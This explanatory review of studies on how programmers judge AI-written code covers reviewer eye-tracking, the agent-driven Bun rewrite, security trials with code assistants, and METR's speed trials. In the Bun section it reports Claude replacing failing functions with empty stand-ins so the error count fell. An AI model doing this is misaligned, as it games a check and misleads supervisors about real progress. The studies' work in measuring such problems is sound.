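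Reviewers looked longer at a passage when it was labeled as AI-written. The time rose from about 15 to 20 seconds for a six-line passage and from about 25 to 40 seconds for a more complicated 25-line passage, but hardly changed for very short ones. The distance their eyes jumped stayed the same. Many participants said they reviewed AI-written code more thoroughly, but their eye movements suggest that they spent more time on it without reading it more closely.

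Some of the extra time may have come from consulting the label rather than from distrust. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as documentation. One engineer's eyes moved back and forth between the prompt and the code. Reviewers might do the same if they had a written requirement for a human colleague's code.

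The label also led different people to look for different things. A test manager expected more logic errors from humans than from AI, and so paid less attention to the logic of labelled code. A developer with two years' experience expected AI-written code to pass the tests and still be logically wrong, and spent about two minutes on a single labelled passage. For any given tool, one of these strategies must be worse, but neither person could know which without a record of the faults in that tool's code.

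The researchers had planted faults in every file, so they could have tested whether the extra time was useful. But they told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and they didn't score how many faults anyone found. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults. That is a correlation, and those people might have found more faults because they were generally more conscientious.

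Both experiments are evidence against the fear that programmers automatically relax when they know an AI wrote the code. They are weaker evidence about complacency on the job. Bainbridge expected operators to stop paying attention after a long run without trouble, but these sessions lasted an hour or two, with an eye tracker running. Also, on a team whose agents write nine-tenths of the code, labeling code as AI-written would no longer help a reviewer decide where to look, because most of the code would have the label.

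Neither experiment measured how often reviewers catch faults in code written by a current agent, so we can't use them to estimate how many faults reviewers miss. Tang and colleagues used the 2024 version of Copilot, which wrote a few dozen lines at a time, while a reviewer today may receive thousands of lines across many files. To measure the detection rate, researchers could plant known faults in an agent's changes to a project that the reviewers work on every day, and count how many they find before approving the changes.

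### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so had caused a long series of crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. In May 2026, Sumner had AI agents translate all of Bun's Zig code, 535,496 lines not counting comments, into Rust. He reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that this took 11 days, with one engineer supervising as many as 64 instances of Claude at once.

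Sumner has an interest in the project's success, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he now works there. He also used a version of Claude that the company had not yet released. He discloses all this at the top of his post, but the account is his own. Willison (2026) confirmed one part of it by searching his installed copy of Claude Code, where he found the names of 563 Rust files. This indicates that Anthropic ships the translated Bun to its customers. It shows that the company relies on the translation, but not how many faults the translation contains.

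No single person could have reviewed the whole translation line by line in that time. Khojah and colleagues allowed up to ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines, which makes 462 lines an hour. This is a time limit and not a measured reading speed, but it gives a sense of scale:

| Code to read | Lines | Hours at 462 lines an hour | Working weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original in Zig | 535,496 | 1,159 | 29 |
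| The Rust version by July 2026 | about 780,000 | 1,688 | 42 |

Sumner would have had to read about 2,000 lines an hour, without sleeping, to get through the original alone in 11 days. His task was also harder than the one in the eye-tracking study, because checking a translation means reading both versions, and code that manages memory is difficult to follow.

Instead, he relied on several layers of checking. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and had it write down the rules. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the translation and two others reviewed it. The reviewers didn't see the first one's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another instance applied their corrections. Park and colleagues found that developers also managed the burden of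 supervision by putting their effort into planning, handing some of the supervision to other agents and turning repeated guidance into reusable documents.

The AI reviewers caught real faults, including one where the translated code asked another library to close a connection but released the connection's memory before the library had finished with it. That code compiled and looked plausible. The Rust compiler also reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through in batches. The last check was Bun's existing test suite, which on one Linux system ran about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and merged the translation once they all passed on every platform.

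Sumner also read a lot of the code himself, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, though he doesn't say how much. Much of his attention went to the process, and when something went wrong he usually changed the agents' instructions rather than correcting the code by hand. At one stage he wanted every part of the program to compile, and Claude began replacing functions that failed with empty stand-ins. Empty functions compile without errors, so a supervisor who looked only at the falling number of errors would have thought that things were going well. Sumner dealt with this and with a series of dubious workarounds by changing the instructions, including adding a new rule for the AI reviewers.

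At least 19 regressions, faults in things that had worked before, got through all of this. Sumner says most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. One involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but with the Rust form that the agents used, the compiler leaves the whole line out of the version it builds for users. This line also added a necessary file to a list, so the released version silently stopped adding it while the developers' own version kept working. A reviewer who didn't know this difference between the languages could compare the two lines for a long time and see nothing wrong.

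Catching another regression required no such knowledge, because a comment marked the faulty value as a stand-in. An agent had entered the number 64 temporarily, and nobody replaced it. As a result, Bun could handle about 270,000 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Presumably no test used that many files. The AI reviewers let the line pass, and Sumner either didn't reach it or didn't notice it.

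People have found 19 regressions in half a million lines, or one for every 28,000. That would be a very good record if these were all of them, but there may be more, and the count leaves out any faults that were already in the Zig version and survived the translation. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. All 19 known regressions now have fixes. He estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year by hand and says that in practice they would never have done it.

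Other AI models also miss some kinds of faults when they check code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments with AI reviewers on functions that break a convention of some field, such as an insurance calculation that always divides by 365 days when the contract requires the actual number. The share of reviews that caught the fault ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the reviewer needed to know beyond what the code showed. A single flat rate in a tax calculation looks suspicious even without outside knowledge. But in all five reviews of a function that estimated interest rates by the wrong method, the AI reviewer instead questioned whether the data were sorted, and judged the function correct.

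Unlike most coding agents, Bun's agents worked from an existing program that defined what the new one should do. A reviewer who was unsure whether a line of Rust was right could check the Zig version. The team also understood the original, and Sumner argues that anyone who did can understand such a literal translation. That is plausible, but he supports it with a short extract rather than a test of his colleagues. A new feature has neither advantage. If an agent adds discount codes to a web shop for the first time, reviewers can't check an earlier version to see whether a discount code should still work on its last day.

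## Experiments on security and belief in security

A program can do everything its users ask and still let an attacker in. Normal use won't reveal the flaw, so programmers get little feedback when they wrongly believe their code is secure. If AI assistants produce misplaced confidence, it should show up in programmers' beliefs about security.

### Five tasks with an early assistant

The best-known trial dates from 2022. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, up to two hours for a series of short programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 participants to have access to an assistant built on Codex, OpenAI's early code generator, and 14 to work without it. Everyone could use the web. AI users typed requests into a separate panel and copied what they wanted from the answers. Two raters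 then judged how secure each solution was.

| Task | Fully secure with AI | Fully secure without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message, to prove who sent it (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open a file only if it is in a permitted folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a name and an age to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

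The file task shows how working code can be insecure. Participants had to write a function that opens files in a folder called `/safedir` and refuses all others. One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then added the instruction not to open anything outside the folder. The assistant returned code that checked whether the path began with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted it. In simplified form:

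```python
def open_safely(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The function opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuses `/private/passwords.txt`, as intended. But `..` in a file path means "go up one folder", so `/safedir/../private/passwords.txt` leads out of the permitted folder. The function opens it anyway because the path begins with `/safedir`. A secure version works out where the path leads, then checks that location. The participant had asked for the right restriction, and the code would pass any ordinary test. To find the flaw, a programmer has to know the trick or look up how to handle paths safely.

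AI users made similar mistakes on other tasks. Some encrypted the text with a cipher that only swaps letters, which is trivial to break. In the database task, the assistant often wrote code that pasted whatever someone typed into the database command, so an attacker could type a command instead of a name, an attack called SQL injection.

The differences in the table are large, but the control group had only 14 people, so each one counts for 7 percentage points. The evidence is strongest for the encryption task, where raters classed the code of 17 of the 33 AI users as insecure, compared with two of the 14 in the control group (*p* = 0.017). The signing result (*p* = 0.039) depends on one secure solution with AI and three without, and an exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives *p* = 0.07. For the database task, Perry and colleagues write that 7% of the control group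 left their code open to SQL injection, but in their table they class 21% of that group's solutions as insecure. The AI group's 36% differs significantly from the first figure (*p* = 0.041) but not from the second (*p* ≈ 0.3).

The researchers also ran a regression that adjusted for security classes, student status and years of programming. After they corrected for testing five tasks, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task. Across all the tasks together, the odds of a secure outcome with AI were about half the control group's odds (interval for the ratio 0.28 to 1.02, *p* = 0.056). This is decent evidence that the assistant did harm, but the abstract makes a stronger claim, that participants with AI wrote "significantly less secure code".

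### Trust, confidence and reworked prompts

Perry and colleagues also had participants rate how secure they thought each solution was. The AI group's average rating was higher than the control group's on all five tasks, although its code was less secure on four of them. This is what one would expect if the assistant caused misplaced confidence. The researchers also report that, among participants who wrote insecure encryption code, the average rating was 3.5 with AI and 2.0 without. This comparison is weak evidence because the control group had only two such participants.

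AI users who trusted the assistant less wrote safer code. On the file task, people with secure solutions rated their trust in the assistant to write secure code at 1.5 on average, and people with insecure solutions rated it at 4.0. The gap on the signing task was similar, but only one AI user solved that task securely.

Participants who wrote safer code also tended to rework the assistant's output more, and 87% of the secure solutions differed substantially from anything it had produced. Many participants used the assistant's last answer as their next prompt, but few of the secure solutions were produced this way. Participants could also change the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how varied its output is. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it wrote insecure code, compared with 70% of those who left it alone.

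As in the Trio trial, participants chose how to use the assistant, so prior knowledge may explain the distrust, the reworking and the safer code. Participants with security experience did copy fewer of the assistant's answers on the encryption task (9%, versus 22% for the others).

### Two trials that found no clear harm

Two other trials from the same period came to different conclusions. For *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues gave students two weeks to write eleven functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which small mistakes in handling memory can leave a program open to attack. Of the 58 who handed in code, half received suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Three of the researchers then spent 22 hours reading the code together, without knowing who had used AI, and marked every security flaw they found.

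The paper's headline result is that AI users produced severe flaws at a rate "no greater than 10% more" than the control group. The 10% is a tolerance that the researchers chose for their test, not a measured increase. The test ruled out a larger increase for functions that compiled (*p* = 0.04), but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed the basic tests (*p* = 0.06). The measured rate of severe flaws per line was up to 22% lower with AI.

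However, the direction of the result depends on the measure. AI users had 2.21 severe flaws per compiled function, about 6% more than the control group's 2.09. They also got more functions to compile, 204 compared with 139, so their working code contained 451 severe flaws in total, compared with 290. Their code was about as safe as the control group's, but a reviewer would have had about 55% more severe flaws to find.

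Sandoval and colleagues found that the students who used the AI wrote 60% of their code themselves and introduced 63% of the flaws, so flaws were about as common in their own code as in the model's. One common flaw was storing only the location of an item's name instead of making a copy, which is dangerous because another part of the program may erase the original. In 17 of the 24 files with this flaw, it first appeared in one of the model's suggestions. When a student made the mistake first, the model often repeated it in later suggestions.

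Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, had 25 people, nearly all students, solve two problems in C, one with Copilot and the other without. The easier problem was to write a sign-in function, and the harder one was to process a file of transactions. The researchers told everyone to write secure code and checked each working solution for a list of possible weaknesses.

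| Problem | Weaknesses checked | Found with Copilot | Found without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (easier) | 11 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Transactions (harder) | 12 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

According to the abstract, Copilot was associated with more secure solutions to harder problems, but the difference was only 0.8 fewer weaknesses and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.36). The interval runs from about 2.8 fewer weaknesses with Copilot to 1.2 more. Of the 17 people whose solutions to both problems worked, eight wrote the more secure one with Copilot and nine without it.

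On the harder problem, participants with Copilot were also more confident that their code was secure. Their code was, if anything, slightly more secure, so this extra confidence may have been justified.

### Why the results differ

The three trials' results conflict less than their abstracts do. Perry and colleagues' interval ranges from severe harm to no effect, and the interval for the harder problem in the Copilot trial includes both benefit and harm. The other two trials used only C, the one language in which Perry and colleagues found no clear harm.

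The tasks probably matter too. In the encryption and signing tasks, security depended largely on one choice of library or method. The assistant often suggested libraries whose own documentation warns that they are insecure. A participant who accepted the suggestion might never see the warning, while somebody searching the web was more likely to come across it. In the shopping list task, the most common flaw was failing to check whether a value was missing, and both the students and Codex often omitted this check.

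An assistant's effect on security depends on what programmers would otherwise use. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes an earlier laboratory study of 54 Android developers, in which those who used the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. An assistant that leads to less secure code than the documentation does could still be safer than copying a careless answer from a website.

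Differences in scoring add to the confusion. Perry and colleagues classed a solution as insecure if it contained one serious mistake, whereas Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws per line. Asare and colleagues gave every weakness on their list equal weight, so failing to release memory counted as much as letting an unauthorized user sign in. All but one of their 38 working solutions failed to release memory, so they could learn nothing about Copilot from that flaw.

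The last two teams also scored only code that worked. As with the accurate games in the zic-zac-zoe trial, this can bias the comparison, because an assistant lets weaker programmers produce working code. That bias would make the assistant look worse than it is, so it strengthens the finding that code written with AI was no less secure line by line.

Studies that compare AI-written code with human code have similar problems. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) reviews several with conflicting conclusions. One compared human and model code on the same 72 tasks, but a single person wrote all of the human code. Another compared more than 500,000 samples, but the models worked from descriptions and function headings taken from the finished human code, arguably a different task from the one the human programmers had.

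### Forty-four professionals, two Java tasks

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent trial with professionals and a better model. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, they recruited 44 developers through a freelancing site and studied their use of security libraries, which provide ready-made functions for jobs such as encrypting a connection but are easy to misuse.

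In one task, developers had to connect a program securely to a server. In the other, they had to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's permission but without the user's password. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The researchers varied the order and told all the developers that their code would be judged on both correctness and security. They excluded five other people for breaking the rules, for example by apparently using AI when it wasn't allowed.

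On each task, 22 developers had Copilot and 22 did not:

| | Connection, with Copilot | Connection, without | Gmail, with Copilot | Gmail, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working solutions | 22 | 22 | 20 | 10 |
| Average time | 14 min | 26 min | 23 min | 62 min |
| Fully secure solutions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreed that they had solved the task securely | 14 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Neutral | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
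| Disagreed | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Copilot doubled the number of working solutions to the Gmail task, and this effect remained significant after adjusting for the developers' backgrounds (*p* = 0.007). Copilot made no significant difference to security.

A server proves its identity with a certificate. A program connecting to it should check that the certificate is genuine and that it belongs to the intended server. On the connection task, none of the 44 developers wrote code that made the second check, so an attacker with a genuine certificate for another site could pose as the server. In addition, 18 developers with Copilot and 19 without it allowed outdated, breakable versions of the encryption standard.

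By contrast, only three developers got the first check wrong, one with Copilot and two without. The Java library checks by default that a certificate is genuine, which protected 41 people regardless of what they knew about certificates. The three who got it wrong had to write extra code to turn the check off.

The solutions to the Gmail task all lacked several protections, including one that stops an attacker from using an intercepted login code. No solution was fully secure, even without AI, so the trial could not have detected harm by counting fully secure solutions. It does show that these tasks were too difficult for the developers to do securely, with or without Copilot. The standard was also strict, because a solution failed if it lacked even one protection.

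### Does AI cause the overconfidence?

On the connection task, three developers without Copilot and one with it admitted that their solution was insecure. On the Gmail task, five without it and two with it did so, bringing the totals to eight of 44 without Copilot and three of 44 with it. Copilot seems to make people less likely to notice that their code is insecure, but the difference of 11 percentage points has a confidence interval of roughly −3 to 25, and Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect.

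In the Gmail figures, some of Copilot's apparent effect on confidence may simply come from its effect on whether the code worked. Without Copilot, 12 of the 22 developers failed to produce working code. People whose program doesn't run have an obvious reason not to call it secure, even if they know nothing about security.

Over the two tasks, 31 of 44 developers with Copilot agreed that they had solved the task securely, as did 31 of 44 without it, and all of them were wrong. About 70% of the professionals in this trial were therefore overconfident, with or without Copilot. At most, Copilot moved a few people from admitting a problem to being neutral.

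Perry and colleagues found that AI users were more confident than others, so the two trials differ. Their participants were mostly students, who may be more easily impressed by an assistant's answer than professionals are. People may also take working code as a sign of secure code. One participant in the Perry trial, for instance, got signing code from the assistant, fixed a missing import, wrote tests for correctness and handed in the insecure result once the tests passed. If so, an assistant that produces working code more often would raise confidence in security even where it doesn't improve security. None of these trials tested this idea directly.

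Most developers in the Copilot trial with professionals never mentioned security in their prompts. Seven did, but five of them had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer still accepted any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. Copilot corrected the mistake when the developer asked it to double-check. The other developer asked for a security review and received sensible advice on storing credentials, but stopped without following it.

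To see whether asking would have helped the rest, the researchers reopened 38 of the saved chats and told Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. This fixed the outdated encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and the missing check of the server's name in 42%. On the Gmail task, Copilot advised protecting secrets but never mentioned several of the missing protections. Asking for a review takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, but a developer who sees it fix a few problems may become more confident in code that still has others.

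### From writing to reviewing

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them do a small task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The engineers could choose to add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug. None of the task descriptions mentioned security.

None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt either, although they had just discussed it in an interview. (One passage in the paper gives the number as 12 of 14.) Only two found a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One, reviewing code that let users update their profiles, noticed that it took the user's identity from the request, so anybody could edit anybody else's profile. The other asked the model whether any security concerns remained, and the answer included attacks that overload a server,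 which the engineer had not considered.

The researchers conclude that AI moves security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. An engineer who writes the profile feature by hand has to decide where the program gets the user's identity, and may think of impostors then. If a model writes it, she first sees that decision as a finished line of code, among many others that look fine. This would not matter if she reviewed the code thoroughly, but one engineer admitted that with AI tools he becomes lazy and doesn't read line by line.

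The account is plausible, and it fits the argument that writing code teaches people about it by forcing them to make decisions. But moving security to the review stage only loses something if engineers would otherwise have thought about it while writing, and the study can't show that they would have, because everyone in it used AI. The professionals who worked without Copilot in another study give some reason to doubt it. They wrote the connection code themselves and knew that the researchers would assess its security, but they all left out the same check.

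The sessions were also short and unpaid, with nothing at stake. One engineer said he was satisfied with the result for the study but wouldn't be in his real job. Participants' experience with AI did not predict who found problems. The researchers call this informative, but only two of the 14 participants succeeded, too few for any such pattern to show up reliably.

Some engineers had developed precautions, such as removing an agent's permission to write files, approving each change separately or asking about security once the feature worked. Bappy and colleagues call these strategies effective where people used them, but their evidence comes from a handful of sessions. The chats that Mousavi and colleagues reopened also show that asking about security once the feature works misses many security problems.

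### What newer models might change

The newest model in these experiments was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they can't show how secure the code of 2026's leading models is. Older estimates are also a poor guide, both because of their age and because the percentage of insecure code depends heavily on the tasks tested. Sandoval and colleagues cite one study in which about 40% of Copilot's suggestions had security flaws and another in which about 2% did. The first used situations chosen because flaws were likely, and the second used ordinary programming exercises.

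Automated scoring could let researchers test each new model as it appears. Egli and Balebako have published a system that gives people and models the same exercises and scores the results with software, but they acknowledge that tools which analyse code without running it can't account for context. Three of the teams above tried such tools and gave up on them. Asare and colleagues found that CodeQL, a widely used one, missed every flaw in their test samples, and Mousavi and colleagues knew of no tool for the Gmail task. A new model could therefore get an excellent automated score and still leave out the check that all 44 professionals forgot.

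If newer models write safer code, the benefit could be large even if programmers learn nothing. Few people in these experiments asked for security, so they got whatever protection the tool included by default, much as the Java default protected developers who never thought about whether certificates were genuine. If a model always wrote code that checked the server's name, many of the same confident developers would be right to believe their code was secure. Such a model would help less where security depends on a decision that nobody has told it about, such as whether customer-service staff may edit a customer's profile.

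## Experiments on speed and belief in speed

In a 2025 trial, experienced developers believed that AI had shortened their tasks by a fifth, when it had lengthened them by about as much. They made this mistake even though an assistant's effect on speed should be easier to judge than its effect on security, since programmers can time their work, whereas a program can run without revealing its security flaws.

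### Sixteen developers, 246 tasks

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI coding tools on real work. The researchers belong to METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Their 16 participants contributed regularly to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average, and METR paid them 150 dollars an hour.

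Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting up anything likely to take more than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. Defining tasks before this decision matters because AI can change how much code people write and how they divide it up. If researchers count lines of code or submitted changes, developers look more productive when they write longer code or submit the same work in smaller pieces.

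On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. They mostly used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including the time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for afterwards.

Everyone worked under both conditions, but nobody did the same task twice, so the trial compares 136 tasks with AI to 110 different tasks without it. To adjust for difficulty, the researchers fitted this equation:

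log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

AI is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, and *e*^β is the factor by which allowing AI multiplies the time. Before adjustment, tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but developers had also forecast, before the random assignment, that these tasks would take somewhat longer. After adjustment for these forecasts, the estimated increase was 19%. METR (2026), in an update on its later research, gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39%.

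### What the developers believed

Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. At the end of the study, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, with a payment for accuracy, and these experts were even further off. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the figures come to:

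| | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured | +19% | 119 |

The developers thought they had saved 20 minutes when they had lost 19, a gap of 39 minutes. The evidence for this misjudgement is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. Even if AI had added only two minutes, the lower end of the interval, the developers' estimate would still have been 22 minutes too low. An alternative method that also accounts for chance in the selection of developers gave a somewhat wider interval, so the data come close to allowing for no slowdown.

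The developers probably judged accurately how long they had worked. They reported their time for each task, and the slowdown calculated from those reports (24%) was nearly the same as the slowdown calculated from the length of the screen recordings for the same tasks (25%). But they couldn't observe how long a task would have taken without AI. A developer who spends 119 minutes and thinks AI cut her time by 20% must believe she would otherwise have needed 119/0.80 = 149 minutes, about 50% more than the true figure.

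The developers were better at judging the tasks than the effect of AI. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Experience did little to correct their view of AI. The labelled recordings imply that each developer worked for about 30 hours on average, with and without AI, but their estimate of the time AI saved fell only from 24% to 20%.

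Some developers found that working with AI took less effort, which may have led them to overestimate their speed, since people tend to judge how well they are doing by how smoothly a task goes. But others noticed no difference in effort, and the trial didn't test whether those who found the work easier overestimated their speed more.

### Why the tasks took longer

One participant maintained jsdom, a project that reproduces most of a web browser in JavaScript. He worked on 19 tasks at weekends, nine of them with AI. The tasks included finding out why some tests ran slowly and writing tests for bugs that users had reported. Cursor's agent ignored conventions that the neighbouring files followed, such as linking each test to its bug report. After he refined his instructions, it sometimes produced three or four good tests in a row, then went wrong until he restarted the session. One batch of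 tests took him over four hours instead of the hour he had expected. His estimates for tasks without AI were also sometimes far too high or far too low, which is why the trial needed many tasks. He found that trying to get the agent to do everything made repetitive work more fun, but he doubted that it made the work faster.

The researchers labelled what developers were doing in 74 of the recordings, totalling 84 hours. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time (about 11 minutes of a 119-minute task) reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and about 4% (about 5 minutes) waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more often. Cursor's records show that they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI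 before discarding the result and doing the work by hand.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. AI was often unreliable, and the developers said it did worse in large, complicated projects. The developers already knew the code well, so they had less use for help, and the slowdown was greater on the kinds of task they knew best. They also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions, which the model had no information about. Naur called this kind of knowledge a programmer's theory.

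The remaining factor was overoptimism. The developers were free not to use AI, so those who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped, which would have brought the slowdown close to zero. If they kept using it because they thought it was saving time, their misplaced confidence contributed to the delay.

The slowdown was not clearly due to a lack of practice with Cursor. The 44% of developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported that he had had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial, and including his tasks would reduce the estimated saving to roughly zero. With so few people, the trial provides little evidence about expert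 users. The evidence for the five likely causes also calls for caution, since most of it rests on small subgroups or on developers' remarks.

Developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast time, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.16) and longer code isn't necessarily better. Those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation. Some developers may have knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier. That would explain why 69% kept using Cursor after the study, but not why they thought AI had saved them time.

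Rule-breaking doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. In 54 labelled recordings of tasks without AI, the researchers found three cases of developers using it. The slowdown was also similar among developers who finished all their assigned tasks. About 12% of tasks had not been through review by the end. The researchers therefore assumed an extra hour of revision for these tasks in one condition and none in the other, and the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

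The result applies to experts working on mature code they knew well, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending it to other settings. They say it doesn't rule out large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. One developer in the trial, who had never used a certain feature of the version-control system Git, thought AI had saved him three hours on it, but this too is only an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

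### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to measure the effect of newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR reported the results in February 2026:

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Minutes for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
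| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 |

Both estimates now point to a time saving, but both intervals include zero. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an estimated saving of about 6%, with an interval from a 16% saving to a 5% loss.

METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because the study missed certain developers and tasks. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

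A trial underestimates the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 10 minutes on five of them and 60 minutes on the other five, an average saving of 35%. If she withholds three of the tasks on which AI saves 60 minutes, the average saving on the remaining seven is (5 × 10 + 2 × 60)/7 ≈ 24 minutes, or 24%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the withheld tasks never enter the trial. The estimate is also too low if the developers who gain most from AI refuse to join.

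However, developers withhold tasks on which they *expect* AI to save a lot of time, and the first trial showed how unreliable such expectations can be. The bias runs in the direction METR suggests only if AI helps more on the tasks where developers expect it to. This seems likely in extreme cases, because a developer who expects a task to take two hours instead of 20 can be badly wrong and still save time. It is much less certain for tasks on which a developer expects to save a few minutes.

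Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the hardest tasks, the finished ones would make work without AI look faster than it is. Developers using agents had trouble reporting their time because they often worked on something else while the agent ran. If an agent runs for an hour and the developer spends 50 minutes of it on another task, she could reasonably report 10 minutes or 60.

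METR nevertheless thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It bases this on the estimates, conversations with participants, and developers' growing reluctance to work without AI. The conversations are weak evidence, since developers in the first trial also believed that AI made them faster. The measured times offer some independent support. We calculate that the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by 31% (interval about 5% to 50%), from 1.19 in the first trial, a 19% slowdown, to 0.82 among the returning developers. This is only a rough guide, because it treats the two results as independent and ignores that six of the original 16 developers didn't return.

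The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate for current agents. METR's newer figures aren't a good replacement either, because they could be heavily biased.

### Self-reported speed in 2026

The developers' error in judging their own speed is a separate finding from the slowdown, since newer tools may well have turned the slowdown into a gain without making people any better at estimating it. In May 2026, METR (2026) knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. The finding therefore comes from 16 people and still needs replication.

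That remark appears in METR's report on a survey it conducted between February and April 2026 of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, doctoral students and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The gains in speed and value differ because AI also leads people to do different tasks. A researcher might build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a day, but the display may add little to the project, and she wouldn't have built it without AI.

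The answers give some reason for doubt. METR worded two questions about value so that the answer to one should follow from the answer to the other, but the results differed noticeably. It also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect published work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively believes they were more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, so keen users of AI could easily be overrepresented.

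Another METR study, an exploratory note, estimated time savings from records of work with AI rather than from opinions. It put the savings for seven METR technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026 at between 1.5 and 13 times on the tasks for which they used it (METR, 2026). The note describes these figures as a soft upper bound and the true gain in productivity as likely to be substantially lower. The figures cover only tasks that people chose to do with an agent, and time saved on such a task is worth less if the task wouldn't have been worth doing without one.

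If developers now do save time, they can still greatly overestimate how much. A developer who believes, like the median respondent, that she works three times as fast would expect a 100-minute task to take 33 minutes. If she really saves 18%, like the returning developers, it takes 82 minutes. The 49-minute gap is larger than the one in the 2025 trial. The two figures come from different people and different kinds of work, so this example only illustrates how the error could grow while the tools improve.

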